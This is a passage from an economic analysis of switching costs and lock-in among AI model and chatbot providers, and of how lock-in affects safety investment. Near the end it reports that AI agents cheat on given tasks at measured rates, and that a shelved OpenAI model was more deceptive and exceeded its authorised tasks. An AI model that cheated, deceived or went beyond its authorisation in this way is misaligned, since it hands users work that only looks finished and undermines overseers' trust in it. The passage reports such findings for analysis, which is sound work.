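PayPal's experience suggests that fine-tuning does not carry over when a company replaces a model. The company has changed the model in an application "many times", its head of AI product, Ren Zhang, said at a VentureBeat event. In internal testing of an agent that helps shoppers find and buy products, PayPal tried a smaller, faster model and fine-tuned it. Accuracy improved, but not enough. PayPal later decided to fine-tune less, because the work takes a specialist team, which has to start again with every new model.

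Another PayPal project put the company's knowledge outside the model. An internal data assistant had access to good data but answered only 43% of questions correctly. Plumb (2026) reports in *PayPal says its AI assistant went from 43% to 95% accuracy* that PayPal added the definitions, query patterns and procedures its employees use, and kept them separate from the model. Accuracy rose to 95% with the same model. Becker's distinction between general and specific training applies here, because fine-tuning is useful only with one model, while any capable model can read a written procedure. But PayPal didn't change models, so the result doesn't show how accurate the assistant would be with a different one.

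At Box, which stores and manages companies' documents, the difficulty in switching models is the harness, the software built around the model. Box's technology chief, Ben Kus, told VentureBeat that engineers tailor this software to the model they start with, and then "a new model just maybe acts differently". Kus expects the harness to affect results more than the choice among leading models, and Box now tests the two in combination. With three harnesses and four models, for example, there are 12 pairs to test, and each new model adds three more. A new model that does badly in a harness built for the old one might do well in a different harness, so some of the companies that went back to their old model may have rejected a better one.

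### What managers expect

Executives tend to think switching is quicker than this. *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core* (Flanigan, 2026) reports a survey of 542 US executives and other decision-makers whose organisations pay for AI. Zapier commissioned the survey in January and February 2026. It sells orchestration software, which connects applications and lets customers change the model behind them, so it profits when executives worry about lock-in.

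Of those surveyed, 89% believed they could switch AI vendors within four weeks, including 41% who thought it would take two to five working days and 13% who thought one day would be enough. Two-thirds had already tried to migrate, and 58% of those said the attempt had failed or had taken significantly more effort than expected.

Of the whole sample, 38% had been through a migration that failed or was unexpectedly hard, but only 11% doubted they could switch within four weeks. So at least 27% had been through a bad migration and still expected to finish the next one within four weeks. They may have been overconfident, or they may have learned from the first attempt what to build.

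The Zapier and VentureBeat results conflict less than they seem to. In VentureBeat's survey, 64% of swaps took a month or less, which is below Zapier's 89% but still a majority. The gap is larger for faster switches. Of the executives Zapier surveyed, 54% expected to finish within a working week, but at most 30% of the swaps in VentureBeat's survey took less than a few weeks. And Zapier asked about changing vendors, which should take longer than changing models.

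Taking four weeks to switch is also tolerable only if the old system keeps running in the meantime. When Zapier asked respondents what would happen if their main AI vendor's services ended tomorrow, 47% said at least one key business function would stop working properly, and another 27% said they relied on AI vendors for most or all of their operations.

### Signs of easy movement

Despite these costs, companies use many models and change them often. Routers, which are often part of a gateway, pick a model for each request. Adobe's marketing agent, for example, has a cheaper model select the relevant background and then sends the prompt to a larger one. International Business Times' *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (2026) cites a report by F5, a networking and security software company, in which organisations used seven models on average and 52% chained or coordinated several. According to Messer,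 81% of enterprises run three or more model families, up from 68%.

Turnover is also fast. Using data from Vercel's gateway for developers, Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that AI models have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* found that high-volume workloads used more than 30 models on average.

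Customers can switch models without switching providers, as Anthropic's did when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, with little effect on the use of other companies' models.

Firms that use several models may still depend mostly on one model or provider. Demirer and colleagues examined usage records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service rather than relying on survey answers. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to 50%. Most of these firms still put over 90% of their usage on a single model, which the researchers interpret as experimentation. Azure offered few widely used models besides OpenAI's at the time, so many of the firms using several models were not buying from more than one provider.

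Customers who use a router still have to check the results themselves. Tetrate sells a router that chooses the model automatically, and its co-founder told VentureBeat that customers start with a single team and make it the default only if the answers stay as good and costs fall. A platform engineering executive at Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, said they would happily change models in the middle of a coding challenge but would "probably stick to the existing model" in a production system.

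Some companies have switched models to save money. Taboga reports that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, whose models are open, to save several million dollars. Anyone can download an open model's trained parameters and run it, so many companies compete to host it, whereas a closed model is available only on its developer's terms.

The shift is much larger in usage figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of the tokens (pieces of text, often about a word long) that OpenRouter processed in January 2026 to 23% in July. But the weekly volume of those closed models nearly tripled, from 4.6 to 13.2 trillion tokens, while everything else on OpenRouter grew from 2.9 to 44.8 trillion. The cheaper models could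 have gained all of that share from new work, without replacing a model in any existing system, as one would expect from Klemperer's "fat-cat" argument.

### Why customers paid six times as much

A year earlier, closed models took about 80% of tokens on the same marketplace, OpenRouter, at roughly six times the price of open models, according to Nagle and Yue (2025) in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, dates the data to May to September 2025 and gives average prices per million tokens of $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, which would make the ratio about eight. Open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance at release and usually closed the gap within 13 weeks.

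Nagle and Yue looked for cases where an open model both scored higher on standard tests and cost less than the closed model in use. Moving that work to open models would have cut total spending by about 70%. If the whole market behaved like OpenRouter, which handles around 1% of it, the saving would be about $25 billion a year. OpenRouter's users chose a service built for switching models, so they are probably less attached to a particular model than most users are.

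Switching costs are one explanation. "People build a whole ecosystem around an existing closed model," Nagle told Eastwood. The $25 billion is the figure before subtracting the cost of leaving that ecosystem. Suppose switching models takes $40,000 of engineers' time. A company that spends $10,000 a month on a closed model would save $8,333 a month with an open one at a sixth of the price and recover the cost in about five months, while one that spends $500 a month would need eight years.

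Paying the same premium can make sense even when switching costs nothing. Suppose a closed model costs 6 cents per insurance claim and gets 2% of claims wrong, while an open one costs 1 cent and gets 4% wrong. If each error costs $5 to fix, the full cost per claim is 16 cents with the closed model and 21 cents with the open one. If an error costs only $1, the open model is cheaper, at 5 cents against 8. Standard tests could easily miss a difference of this size on a particular company's claims. Nagle and Yue list other possible reasons for paying the premium, including legal recourse against an established provider, security worries about foreign models, caution about unfamiliar brands and ignorance of what is available. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

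Nagle and Yue point out that customers could have made some of the saving by moving to better and cheaper closed models. Distrust of open models cannot explain why they didn't, but inattention or switching costs could. Demirer and colleagues compared companies hosting the same open model on OpenRouter. Changing host requires no new prompts because the model is the same, yet a 10% lower price was associated with only about 11% more use. Something besides relearning must have kept customers where they were, perhaps speed, reliability or habit. The estimate rests on day-to-day price changes, so it would miss customers who move slowly. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also found a weak response to price and took it as a sign that many users will pay more for quality, capabilities or stability.

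Customers still pay a premium for closed models, even though open models now process more tokens. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, reports that open models processed 56% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in August 2026, up from less than 10% in December 2025. They accounted for only 14% of spending, because closed models' tokens still cost about 7.8 times as much. Customers appear to be giving bulk work to cheap models and keeping expensive ones for work where mistakes matter more, as in the claims example. Switching costs probably also keep some work on closed models. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, expects open models to gain further, partly because many harnesses and coding tools are not yet built to work with whichever model a customer chooses.

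### How firmly companies are held

If nearly half of the companies in VentureBeat's survey replaced a production model within a year, companies in general can switch. They still have reason to ignore small improvements, because a new leading model arrives every few months and the advantage may not last. If a rival's lead lasts four months and the swap again costs $40,000, switching has to be worth more than $10,000 a month. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, priced 20% below the version it replaced. A 20% saving over four months would cover the cost of a swap only for a customer spending more than $50,000 a month. The price gap between open and closed models is far larger and has lasted more than a year, so it can justify a move for customers who spend much less.

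A rival that leaks slightly less data or gives slightly better advice has the same $40,000 to overcome.

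## Paying chatbot users: how often they leave, and whether safety moves them

Switching costs should be as low for private chatbot subscribers as anywhere in the AI market. A subscriber to ChatGPT or Claude can cancel in a few clicks and get a rival's standard plan for about $20 a month, without paying engineers or rebuilding a harness.

### Who pays, and for how long

The most detailed evidence comes from card payments. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, studied 114 billion credit and debit card transactions by 174 million US consumers between January 2021 and April 2026. They identified payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Someone who pays for ChatGPT with a card outside the data would look like a non-payer, so the main analysis uses only months in which a consumer made at least 20 transactions, which suggests that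 the data include their main card. That filter left 82 million consumers, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*. The records belong to the payments company Fiserv, which pays one of the four researchers as a consultant. He states that Fiserv did not direct the work.

In April 2026, 2.9% of these consumers paid for at least one of the four services. 2.4% paid for OpenAI's and 0.5% for Anthropic's, with some people paying for more than one service. Consumers earning over $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely to pay as those earning under $50,000, and people under 55 were 1.8 times as likely to pay as those 55 and older. Nearly all paying consumers had plans costing $30 a month or less.

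Most new customers stop paying within a year. The table gives the retention rate, which is the share still paying after a stated period. The figures come from Kitson's *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%* (2026), except xAI's twelve-month figure, which comes from *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

| Provider | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
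|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 77% | 65% | 55% | about 45% |
| Anthropic | about 65% | about 50% | about 40% | about 30% |
| xAI | about 65% | about 50% | about 40% | about 33% |
| Google | – | – | – | just over 20% |

Netflix and Spotify kept about 70% of their customers for a year in the same data, according to Faisal (2026), in *Harvard Study*. The comparison is useful because a customer who changes cards or starts paying through Apple's app store can look like someone who has cancelled, and this error should affect Netflix as well as ChatGPT. The median business software company keeps 91% of its revenue from year to year, but Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, warns that business software is not directly comparable.

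A PNC Bank report found that AI subscriptions were "getting stickier" and lasted seven months on average, according to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*. That average fits the OpenAI retention figures in the table quite well. If retention falls steadily between those points, the average new customer pays for about seven of the first twelve months.

The losses also come early. Of every 100 new OpenAI customers, 23 leave within the first month and another 32 leave over the next eleven. Between the sixth month and the twelfth, OpenAI loses only about 3% of its remaining customers a month. Someone who leaves after four weeks has had little time to learn how the model behaves or build up a history with it, so early departures are almost no evidence of how hard it would be for a settled user to switch.

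### From cancellations to switching costs

Egan and colleagues infer that switching costs are low from three patterns in card statements, which don't measure those costs directly. Few customers stay for a year, fewer than before pay for two services at once, and more change provider when a new model comes out.

The low retention is the weakest of these pieces of evidence, because customers who stop paying OpenAI may not have gone to a competitor. They may have stopped using AI, or stayed with ChatGPT on the free version, which still has their old conversations and works the way they are used to.

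The paper's figures suggest that most people who stop paying OpenAI then pay nobody. If 2.9% of consumers pay some provider and 2.4% pay OpenAI, only 0.5% pay a rival without also paying OpenAI. If half of the people who ever paid OpenAI have since stopped, they also make up 2.4% of consumers, so at most about a fifth of them could be paying a rival, and the rest pay nobody. The one-half figure is a guess, but the share paying a rival stays well below 50% unless far fewer people have stopped paying than the retention figures imply.

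Many of these people probably decided that a paid plan was not worth $20. *What is Generative AI Worth?* surveyed representative samples of US adults on how much money they would accept to go without AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the average was $124.50, but the median was $11.40. A few people value chatbots very highly and most do not, which would explain the small number of subscribers and the early cancellations.

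Low retention does show, though, that the forgetfulness Einav and colleagues studied cannot be what sustains the chatbot market, since enough customers evidently notice the monthly charge.

The decline in multihoming, the practice of paying for several providers at once, needs a little more theory. Egan and colleagues built a model of demand on an approach that the economist Matthew Gentzkow published in 2007. Each service has a value to the customer, *V*, after subtracting its price, and the value of having two services is

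*V*(both) = *V*(A) + *V*(B) + *Γ*

where *Γ* is positive if each service makes the other more useful and negative if they do the same job. Take someone who gets $30 a month of use from ChatGPT and $28 from Claude, at $20 each. The net values are $10 and $8. If *Γ* is zero, the person buys both and is $18 better off. If *Γ* is −15, having both is worth only $3, so the person buys ChatGPT alone. Now Anthropic releases a better model and Claude becomes worth $32. The customer for whom *Γ* is −15 drops ChatGPT and moves to Claude, which is now worth $12 after its price. The customer for whom *Γ* is zero was paying for both already and changes nothing.

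As chatbots come to do the same jobs, fewer people should pay for two and more should switch at each release, and Egan and colleagues observe both. To estimate *Γ*, which measures whether people treat two services as substitutes, they have to separate it from enthusiasm, since a person who loves AI may buy every service. Following the same people for many months helps, because an enthusiast who sees no connection between the services is as likely to pay for Claude in months with ChatGPT as in months without it, while someone who treats them as substitutes pays for Claude mainly when their ChatGPT subscription has lapsed. According to 凤凰网, the correlation between a consumer's taste for OpenAI and for Anthropic was 0.89, and tastes for a particular provider were small compared with the taste for AI as a whole.

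This is good evidence that customers see the services as similar, but it doesn't show that they find it easy to switch. A person who has spent a year setting up ChatGPT might also stop paying for Claude because keeping up with both has become too much trouble. The decline in multihoming may even raise switching costs, since a customer who has settled on one model has to learn the other from scratch.

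Figures from YipitData, a company that tracks spending through emailed receipts, give some support to the idea that knowing a second model makes it easier to leave the first. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of December 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of those without a Claude subscription were still paying for ChatGPT, compared with 72.5% of those who had one. However, the gap may instead reflect that people with two subscriptions are more likely to cancel subscriptions in general.

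### What happens when a new model comes out

Model releases give the most direct evidence of switching. Kitson reports that when OpenAI or Anthropic releases a better model, the share of the other company's customers who start paying for it rises by about 25% that month and by 23% the next. The figures cover people who paid only the rival company in the month before.

That 25% is an increase in the number of customers who switch in an ordinary month, not a share of all customers. If 2% of a rival's customers switch over in an ordinary month, a release would raise that to 2.5%. A quarter of all OpenAI's customers would be 0.6% of consumers, which is more than Anthropic's entire paying base.

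*Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* examined app-store figures for seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. It found that big launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category, with little sign that the leading assistants took users from each other. But people can download a free app without deleting another, while those who pay $20 a month have more reason to choose. Releases could easily bring more users to every chatbot while also causing some paying customers to switch.

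Price might also move paying users. Egan and colleagues' model implies that a 10% price rise would cut demand by 46%. If OpenAI raised a $20 plan to $22, it would keep 54 of every 100 customers, and their total monthly payments would fall from $2,000 to $1,188. Under the standard rule for a firm selling one product, the most profitable margin is the price divided by 4.6, the ratio of the fall in demand to the price rise. That is about $4.35 on a $20 plan. A provider whose customers rarely left over price could charge a much larger margin.

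This estimate is hard to reconcile with the worker in the earlier example, who would lose $1,050 of output by changing models and so would not leave over $2 a month. Perhaps most private subscribers do less valuable work with their chatbots, or relearn faster. They can also switch to the free version without losing anything they have learned. And demand in any month includes many first-time subscribers, who have no switching cost yet. The estimate therefore describes the market better than it describes a long-standing customer. It also depends on the model's assumptions, as Nordqvist points out, and is far higher than the response Demirer and colleagues found among developers on OpenRouter.

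Temporary price cuts, which Dubé and colleagues used to detect switching costs in groceries, would make a cleaner test. Providers often offer free months and student discounts, so the same test should be possible for chatbots.

Egan and colleagues are probably right that switching costs are low for the typical paying consumer, though they have stronger evidence that the services seem alike than that a settled user could easily leave. The figures also stop in April 2026, only a few months after Google began connecting Gemini to its customers' Gmail, photos and search history through a feature called Personal Intelligence. Lisa suggests that this kind of integration may decide which companies keep their customers. Users would find it harder to replace a chatbot that has read ten years of their email.

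### The boycott of ChatGPT

Customers who can easily leave a provider could in principle punish it for behaviour they think dangerous, and many tried to in early 2026. On 27 February, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks, hours after the government broke with Anthropic over limits on military use. A campaign called QuitGPT, which had started earlier over an OpenAI executive's political donations, then quickly gained a much larger audience.

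According to the first figures, which TechCrunch published from the app-tracking company Sensor Tower, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on 28 February from the day before. Claude's US downloads rose by 51% that day, and Claude reached the top of Apple's chart of free apps.

Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February and advertised during the Super Bowl three days later, so Claude was already gaining users for other reasons. But neither can explain a jump on one particular Saturday more than three weeks after the release, so the daily figures are fairly good evidence that people were reacting to the Pentagon agreement itself.

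The 295% rise means almost four times as many uninstalls as the day before, but it doesn't show how many people deleted the app, because the day before may have seen very few uninstalls. It also doesn't show what those people gave up. Deleting an app is free, takes a minute to undo, and does not cancel a subscription.

Paid subscriptions are a better test of commitment, but the boycott's effect on them is much harder to detect. Anthropic's paying customers tripled between January and April 2026. Kitson attributes this growth to the release of Claude 4.6, but the boycott happened in the middle of that period, so either could have caused it.

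Anthropic's paying customers tripled to 0.5% of consumers, a gain of about 0.33%. Egan and colleagues' average for releases allows a rough check of whether a new model could explain this. Suppose, generously, that 5% of OpenAI's customers start paying Anthropic in an ordinary month. If a release raised that flow by the average 25% in one month and 23% in the next, Anthropic would gain an extra 0.06% of consumers, less than a fifth of the actual gain. A typical release therefore cannot explain the growth if it only draws customers from OpenAI. The boycott may have contributed, as may an unusually good model, the advertising, and people who had never paid for a chatbot before. Weekly card data for February would help separate these causes, because most of the month had passed before the Pentagon agreement.

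The data on OpenAI are clearer. YipitData tracked subscribers from the end of December to the end of June, a period that includes the whole boycott. Counting those with and without Claude subscriptions together, about 80% of ChatGPT's December subscribers were still paying in June. The retention table gives a rough baseline for normal times, when about 82% of OpenAI customers who stay six months stay another six. The two figures come from different panels with different mixes of old and new customers, and YipitData warns that it misses some cancellations, which would inflate its retention figure. Even so, if the boycott had driven away a tenth of OpenAI's settled subscribers, the gap should have been larger than two points.

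People who already paid for both services could leave ChatGPT most easily, and they left more often than other subscribers. But they made up under 6% of YipitData's sample. Even if the boycott caused the entire difference in how often the two groups left, it would account for fewer than 200 departures among some 43,000 people.

The episode is still evidence against the most pessimistic version of the argument about third-party safety. The protesters objected mainly to surveillance and autonomous weapons, which threaten people other than the subscriber. Some subscribers switched, which they would have had no reason to do if they cared only about output. It helped that a chatbot of similar quality was available for the same price or free. But they were reacting to a company's contract, which was front-page news and easy to have an opinion about. Their reaction doesn't show that customers would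 respond the same way to a laboratory's test results.

### What a safer model is worth to its buyers

Surveys in which people say they care about AI safety are weak evidence of what they would pay for, because respondents give up nothing by saying so. Researchers could learn more from a choice experiment that offers people two chatbots differing in price, quality and safety record. By varying the three independently, they could estimate how many dollars a month a better safety record is worth to people. They would have to describe protection of the user and protection of strangers separately, because a buyer may pay for only one.

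*What is Generative AI Worth?* used similar choices to value access to chatbots, but did not offer safety as an option. Its results suggest a ceiling on what people would pay to protect themselves. The median user would give up all chatbots for $11.40 a month. Giving them up would also avoid all the risks of using them, so protection from those risks should not be worth much more than $11.40 to that user, who might conceivably pay a safety premium of a few dollars but not $20. The ceiling does not apply to protecting others, for which people sometimes pay more than the product is worth to them. It also does not apply to the minority who value chatbots at hundreds of dollars a month and raise the average to $124.50.

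Egan and colleagues' estimate of price sensitivity implies that if testing and safeguards added 10% to the price of a plan and customers saw no benefit, 46% of them would leave. To avoid a net loss of customers, the provider would need them to value the extra safety at about $2 a month.

Paying users can value a chatbot's safety only if they can see it, and until recently there was little public information about it. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public table of how often AI agents cheat on the tasks they are given. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

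This kind of cheating mostly hurts the customer, who receives work that only looks finished, so it should affect demand as any other defect does. The spread between AI models is also very large by the standards of consumer products. A car buyer who read that one car's brakes failed sixty times as often as another's would know to choose the safer car.

There are reasons to expect a weaker response. Gray Swan chose scenarios in which an agent might cheat, so the rates in everyday use are probably much lower. Many subscribers only ask their chatbot questions and never use it as an agent, and those who do may not catch the cheating. Suppose the true rates in ordinary work were a hundredth of those in the table. An agent given 100 tasks a month would then cheat about once every two years if it were Claude Fable 5.2, once every ten years if it were GPT-6.2 Astra, and once every seven weeks if it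 were Gemini 3.8 Flash. A careful user might notice the cheating by Gemini, but would have to rely on the table to learn that Claude and GPT differ.

Google has models near both ends of the list. A customer alarmed by the score of Gemini 3.8 Flash can switch to Gemini 4 Neon and cut the rate from 62.8% to 8.0% without leaving Google or giving up its stored conversations and links to Gmail. The switch would make the customer safer without losing Google any business, so the table puts less pressure on Google than on a company whose best model scores badly.

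The tracker is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on sales. Researchers could do so by comparing subscriptions in the weeks before and after its launch for providers with good and bad scores. As with the boycott, the effect would be hard to isolate, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new models in November and those releases may explain any change in December.

### What caution costs

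If customers follow new models and give safety little attention, a provider that holds a model back for safety reasons will lose some of them. This is the strongest argument that low switching costs can do harm. In September 2026, OpenAI had to choose whether to hold a model back. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

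The card data allow a rough estimate of the cost. Suppose again that 2% of OpenAI's customers move to a particular rival in an ordinary month. If that rival releases a better model while OpenAI has nothing new, OpenAI loses an extra 0.5% of its customers in the first month and slightly less in the second, or about 1% in total. Consumer subscriptions brought in about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the beginning of 2026, so it would lose about 0.6% of its revenue. OpenAI would also wait about a month longer for the customers its own release would attract.

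A company can afford the revenue it loses to one delayed release. The loss grows if caution delays every release, because customers leave each time a rival releases a model first, and if the company falls so far behind that customers no longer see the services as equals. Egan and colleagues find that consumers are sensitive to quality, and they identify a lasting lead in quality as the one thing that could give a provider real power over prices. A provider seeking that lead has reason to cut testing short.

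Low switching costs also reduce the penalty, since customers who leave can easily return. Someone who moved to Claude in October could have gone back to ChatGPT in November, particularly if their old conversations were still there. With high switching costs, OpenAI would have lost fewer existing customers during the delay, but newcomers who chose a rival in those weeks would have been much harder to win later. Newcomers matter a great deal in this market because only 2.9% of consumers pay so far.

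It is also unclear how much OpenAI sacrificed by shelving the model. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and OpenAI could have lost more customers by releasing it than it lost through the delay, especially among companies. The model released in its place had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table. A provider would face a harder choice with a model that served its own customers well and was dangerous only to other people. It would lose just as many subscribers by delaying that model, and those who stayed would gain nothing from the wait.

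## Formal models of how lock-in affects safety investment

Economic theory supports two opposite predictions about lock-in and safety. Lock-in may weaken safety, because customers who cannot leave cannot punish a careless provider. It may instead protect safety, because a provider with secure customers can delay a release without losing them and has years of future profit to lose in a scandal. Both predictions draw on older work about what keeps sellers honest when buyers cannot inspect what they are buying.

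### Repeat custom as a guarantee of quality

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked why a firm would deliver good quality if no court could force it to. In their model, managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. Customers cannot judge a product before buying it, but they learn its quality afterwards and tell everyone else, so a firm that cheats once can never again sell at the high-quality price.

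Even with word of mouth this perfect, firms cheat if competition has driven the price down to cost, because they have no profits to lose when customers leave. Firms keep their promises only if the price is far enough above cost that the future profits they would lose exceed the one-time gain from cheating.

Suppose a chatbot company spends $10 per customer in each period if it tests its model properly and $6 if it skimps on testing, and the interest rate is 5% per period. At a price of $12, proper testing earns $2 per customer each period forever, which is worth $40 today. Skimping earns $6 once, which is worth $5.71 today, so the company tests properly. At a price of $10, proper testing earns nothing, so the company skimps. The two choices are worth the same at a price of $10.20.

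Lock-in affects both sides of this comparison, because fewer customers leave after a bad experience and the company can charge more to those who stay. Klein and Leffler assume that every customer leaves, but the calculation can be adapted to the case where only some leave and the company keeps skimping on the rest. At $12, the company tests properly only if more than 70% of its customers would leave on discovering that it had skimped. At $20, the threshold falls to 30%, because each customer now represents $200 of future profit.

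Lock-in can strengthen or weaken the company's incentive to test properly. Suppose the price is $12 and 60% of customers would leave, which is too few to keep the company careful. If lock-in raises the price to $20 and lowers the share who would leave to 50%, the company starts testing properly. If the share falls to 20% at the same $20 price, the company still skimps on testing.

A regulator can deter skimping even when customers can't leave. If skimping might lead the regulator to close the service after the first period, a 30% risk of closure is enough to keep the provider careful at $20, compared with 70% at $12. Lock-in therefore makes a withdrawal order a stronger deterrent, as long as the provider believes the regulator would issue one.

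Klein and Leffler's model assumes unusually well-informed customers. If customers learn about cheating slowly, or new customers never hear of it, cheating stays profitable for longer and the price has to be higher to prevent it. Customers also have to know which firm made the product and care about the fault. When an insurer's chatbot gives bad advice, policyholders may not know whose model it runs on, and then every provider loses trust instead of only the careless one. If skimping makes the model easier to misuse against strangers, the subscribers may all stay because they aren't the ones harmed.

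### Quality for the customers who might leave

A provider deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost has to estimate what customers would pay for it. In 1975 the economist Michael Spence pointed out that a monopoly makes this choice with incomplete information. The price it can charge depends on its marginal customers, the ones close to not buying at all, and doesn't reflect how much everyone else values quality.

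Suppose a chatbot has 100 subscribers, and protecting their stored files better would cost $150 a month. The average subscriber would pay $3 a month for the protection, or $300 in total. But the subscribers who are close to cancelling have stored few files and would pay only $1. If the provider raises the price by more than $1, it loses them, so it can collect only about $100 and doesn't add the protection. The provider can also make the opposite mistake. If the subscribers close to cancelling would pay $3 and the rest only $1, it could add the protection and raise everyone's price by $3, even though most subscribers value the protection at only $1.

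Locked-in customers are unlikely to leave, so a provider has little commercial reason to consider what they want. It will tend to choose the safety features that newcomers and casual users care about, which may be quite different from those that matter to a company with three years of claims files on the provider's servers.

A regulator that wants to correct the choice needs to know how much the average customer values the safeguard. It cannot get this figure from market prices, as Spence pointed out, but it could estimate it with choice experiments.

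### Racing, with and without secure customers

The argument that lock-in protects safety depends partly on how a provider behaves when a rival is close behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, the resulting disaster is equally bad for every team.

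How much risk teams will take to win depends on their enmity, which also runs from 0 to 1. At 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. To overtake the leader, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, which would give it a 20% chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40% chance of a success worth 0.5 to it. Both options have an expected value of 0.2, so the runner-up has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the runner-up would benefit from cutting its own safety enough to win.

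A leader with twice the lead could therefore be twice as careful. More competitors usually make disaster more likely, because the gap between the best two teams tends to be smaller. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is 1, the paper's formulas give an 83% chance of disaster with two teams and 92% with five. If teams know nobody's capability, including their own, they take more care, and the chances fall to 75% and 90%.

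This model has no customers, but enmity roughly corresponds to what a commercial provider loses by coming second. A provider loses less if its subscribers stay when a rival releases a better AI model. In the example, halving enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 would raise the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8.

But lock-in also makes new customers more valuable, as in the earlier two-period example, so a provider racing to win them loses more by coming second. Lock-in should therefore make the race less intense in a mature market, where most customers already have a provider, and more intense in a young one, such as the consumer market for chatbots.

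The model also leaves out the temptation for commercial providers to neglect harms that fall on others. It assumes that a disaster is as bad for the team that caused it as for everyone else, which gives each team its own reason to be careful. But a provider whose AI model helps someone commit fraud may bear almost none of the loss.

### How lock-in can discourage monitoring

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) makes the most detailed formal case that lock-in harms safety. Its model has one provider, one deployer, and a regulator whose rules are fixed in advance. The provider first chooses how open its model is to inspection (*t*) and how much it does to reduce harm (*e*, called mitigation). The deployer sees both choices, decides whether to adopt the model, and then chooses how closely to monitor it (*m*).

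Harm occurs with probability *θ* − *e*, where *θ* is the risk if the provider does nothing. Evidence that is solid enough to act on emerges with a probability that rises with both openness and monitoring:

*p* = 1 − exp(−*t* − *m*)

(The general version has a weight on each term, which the paper's numerical example sets to 1.)

The provider receives a fixed benefit if the deployer adopts its model. It pays for openness and mitigation, and it expects to pay a penalty that depends on the chance of harm and the chance of evidence. The deployer receives a fixed value from the model, pays for monitoring and suffers the harm, but can recover part of its loss when there is evidence. If it could switch freely, it would recover a share *δ*. With a switching cost of *s*, it recovers only

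*δ* / (1 + *s*)

because a provider has less reason to compensate a customer whose threat to leave is not credible. If *δ* is 1, a switching cost of 1 halves what the deployer can recover, and a switching cost of 9 cuts it to a tenth.

When lock-in limits what a deployer can do with evidence of harm, the deployer has less reason to pay for monitoring. Evidence then emerges less often, so the provider expects to pay fewer penalties and does less to reduce harm. Lock-in also weakens another incentive for safety. A provider that makes its model safer can expect the deployer to monitor less, which lowers the risk of a penalty for any remaining harm. The provider gains little from this if the deployer was hardly monitoring already.

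The deployer adopts any model that meets a minimum standard of openness, which a public body's purchasing rules might set. The provider meets the standard and goes no further, since more openness would cost it money and generate evidence against it. Burnat and Davidson call it proxy compliance when the provider meets the visible standard but does less to reduce harm than would be best for society. An inspector who checked only the documents could not tell whether the provider's customers were locked in or could easily switch.

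In the paper's numerical example, the initial risk *θ* is 0.6, the minimum openness is 0.2 and every other constant is 1. The two choices then satisfy

*m* = (0.6 − *e*) × exp(−0.2 − *m*) / (1 + *s*)

*e* = 1 − exp(−0.2 − *m*) / (1 + *m*) + *Δ*

where *Δ* is the extra exposure to penalties that independent auditors create, and mitigation stops at 0.6 because no harm is left to prevent. The table shows the results without auditors. Burnat and Davidson give the rows for switching costs of 1 and 9. The other two rows are not in the paper and come from solving the same equations for the extreme cases.

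| Switching cost *s* | Share of loss recoverable | Monitoring *m* | Chance of evidence *p* | Mitigation *e* | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| without limit | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

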